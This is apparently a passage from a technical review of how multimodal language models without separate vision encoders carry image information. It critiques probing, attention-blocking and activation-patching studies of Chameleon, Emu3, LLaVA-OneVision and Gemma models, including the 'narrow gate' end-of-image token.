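Their conclusion that an encoder strips out the detail needed to recover exact text is too strong. The zeros show only that one kind of readout, trained on fewer than 200 pages, failed on these three models. Gemma 4 31B has an encoder and scores 92.0 on questions about infographics, compared with 88.4 for the encoder-free 12B model. That would be hard to explain if the 31B model's encoder discarded the letters. Zheng and colleagues also rebuilt photographs well from the features of frozen encoders, using a large decoder.

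In Gemma, the decoder recovers less detail from deeper layers. The correlation between the edges in the reconstructed and original pictures was 0.31 at the first layer tested, 0.23 at layer 6 and 0.10 at layer 12. This fits the idea that the early layers turn pixels into something more abstract, as an encoder does, but the later features may just be harder for this decoder to invert.

### Where does image information reach the text?

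Even at the right layer, a readout can miss information that sits in an unexpected token. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to generate both images and text, with four models built in other ways. They studied the end-of-image token, which separates the picture from the text after it.

The researchers tested which tokens the models rely on by stopping the text tokens from attending either to this marker or to all the other image tokens. The table shows scores for captions and for questions about photographs.

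| Model and task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Serra and colleagues call the marker a "narrow gate" and write that blocking it does more damage in both jointly trained models than blocking all the other image tokens. That holds for Chameleon, but Emu3 depends more on the other tokens when answering questions. A model can usually answer some questions about photographs by guessing, so LLaVA-OneVision's score of zero suggests that the block disrupted the model in other ways besides hiding the picture.

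Patching gives cleaner evidence. The researchers took the marker's activations from a run on a photograph of one animal and put them into a run on a photograph of another. Chameleon then ranked the first animal's name above the second's in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75%. The same patch had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision, where the information is spread over many image tokens.

In Chameleon, photographs of the same class had similar features at the ordinary image tokens in early layers, but much less similar ones after layer 10. Their features at the marker stayed similar. A researcher who averaged only the image tokens in a late layer might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had lost the object's class.

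It isn't clear what creates the gate. Chameleon and Emu3 both generate images, and both first compress a picture into discrete codes, so they aren't strictly encoder-free. The gate can also change. When Serra and colleagues hid the marker during fine-tuning, the model learned to pass the information through other tokens.

Inkling-Small may do something similar. Harwath and colleagues found that its image and sound tokens barely changed with context at most depths, but the tokens marking the boundaries between inputs changed sharply after layer 12. This could explain why joining the inputs late lowered Inkling's accuracy even though its image tokens looked unaffected. Patching the boundary tokens, as Serra and colleagues did in Chameleon, would test this.

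### A probe that is accurate at every layer

Chameleon also provides an example of a probe that is too accurate to be useful. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Chameleon-7B 500 text-only questions, 250 about following directions and 250 about logical expressions. A linear probe on all 4,096 features of the last token told the two kinds of question apart with 100% accuracy at each of the 32 layers.

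The two sets of questions use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other. The probe could succeed by detecting this difference in vocabulary, so its accuracy doesn't show where the model reasons about space.

In a more selective intervention, Zhang and colleagues calculated the direction between the average embeddings of text and image tokens and removed it from the activations. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on spatial directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. At layer 20, it had almost no effect on spatial directions. They conclude that the model uses structure from its visual training to reason about space in words.

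The low baseline makes that conclusion less certain. In one set of runs, the unmodified model answered only 41.2% of the yes-or-no direction questions correctly, while guessing would give about 50%. Losing spatial information should push accuracy towards 50%, not further below it. The intervention may partly have stopped the model from giving a usable answer, although none of 101 random directions had such a selective effect.

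Zhang and colleagues also trained a more informative probe, using only the direction questions. It predicted whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start, with 84.2% accuracy at layer 5, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. The same approach would help with pictures. Predicting which way an arrow points in otherwise matched diagrams is much harder than separating photographs from diagrams, which a probe could do perfectly at every layer.

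### What carries over from probing encoders?

Probes still need the same tests on new images and the same controls for correlated cues. Choosing the layer and token on separate validation images matters more, because there are more combinations to search. With 280 image tokens per picture, Gemma 4 12B has 13,440 combinations of layer and image token, compared with 2,364 in ViT-Base.

Researchers also need to report whether the question or the image came first, because the question can affect the image tokens only if it comes before them. A probe trained with one order may not work with the other.

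For models like EVEv2, a random-weights baseline is not enough to measure what visual training added. EVEv2's image weights started as copies of a language model's weights, which might already transform patches in useful ways, so researchers could also probe the model with those starting weights. Gemma 4 12B was trained from scratch, so the obvious comparisons are a copy with random weights and raw pixels. Harwath and colleagues report neither comparison for their image tasks.

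Much of what researchers have measured in encoders also remains untested in models without one. Harwath and colleagues' image tasks cover categories, but not depth, surface orientation or the relations between objects. Serra and colleagues did not test a model that takes in patches directly, so their results can't show whether Gemma 4 12B has a narrow gate. These studies also don't compare a probe with the model's answer to the same question about a picture. Without that comparison, we don't know whether removing the encoder narrows the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers.
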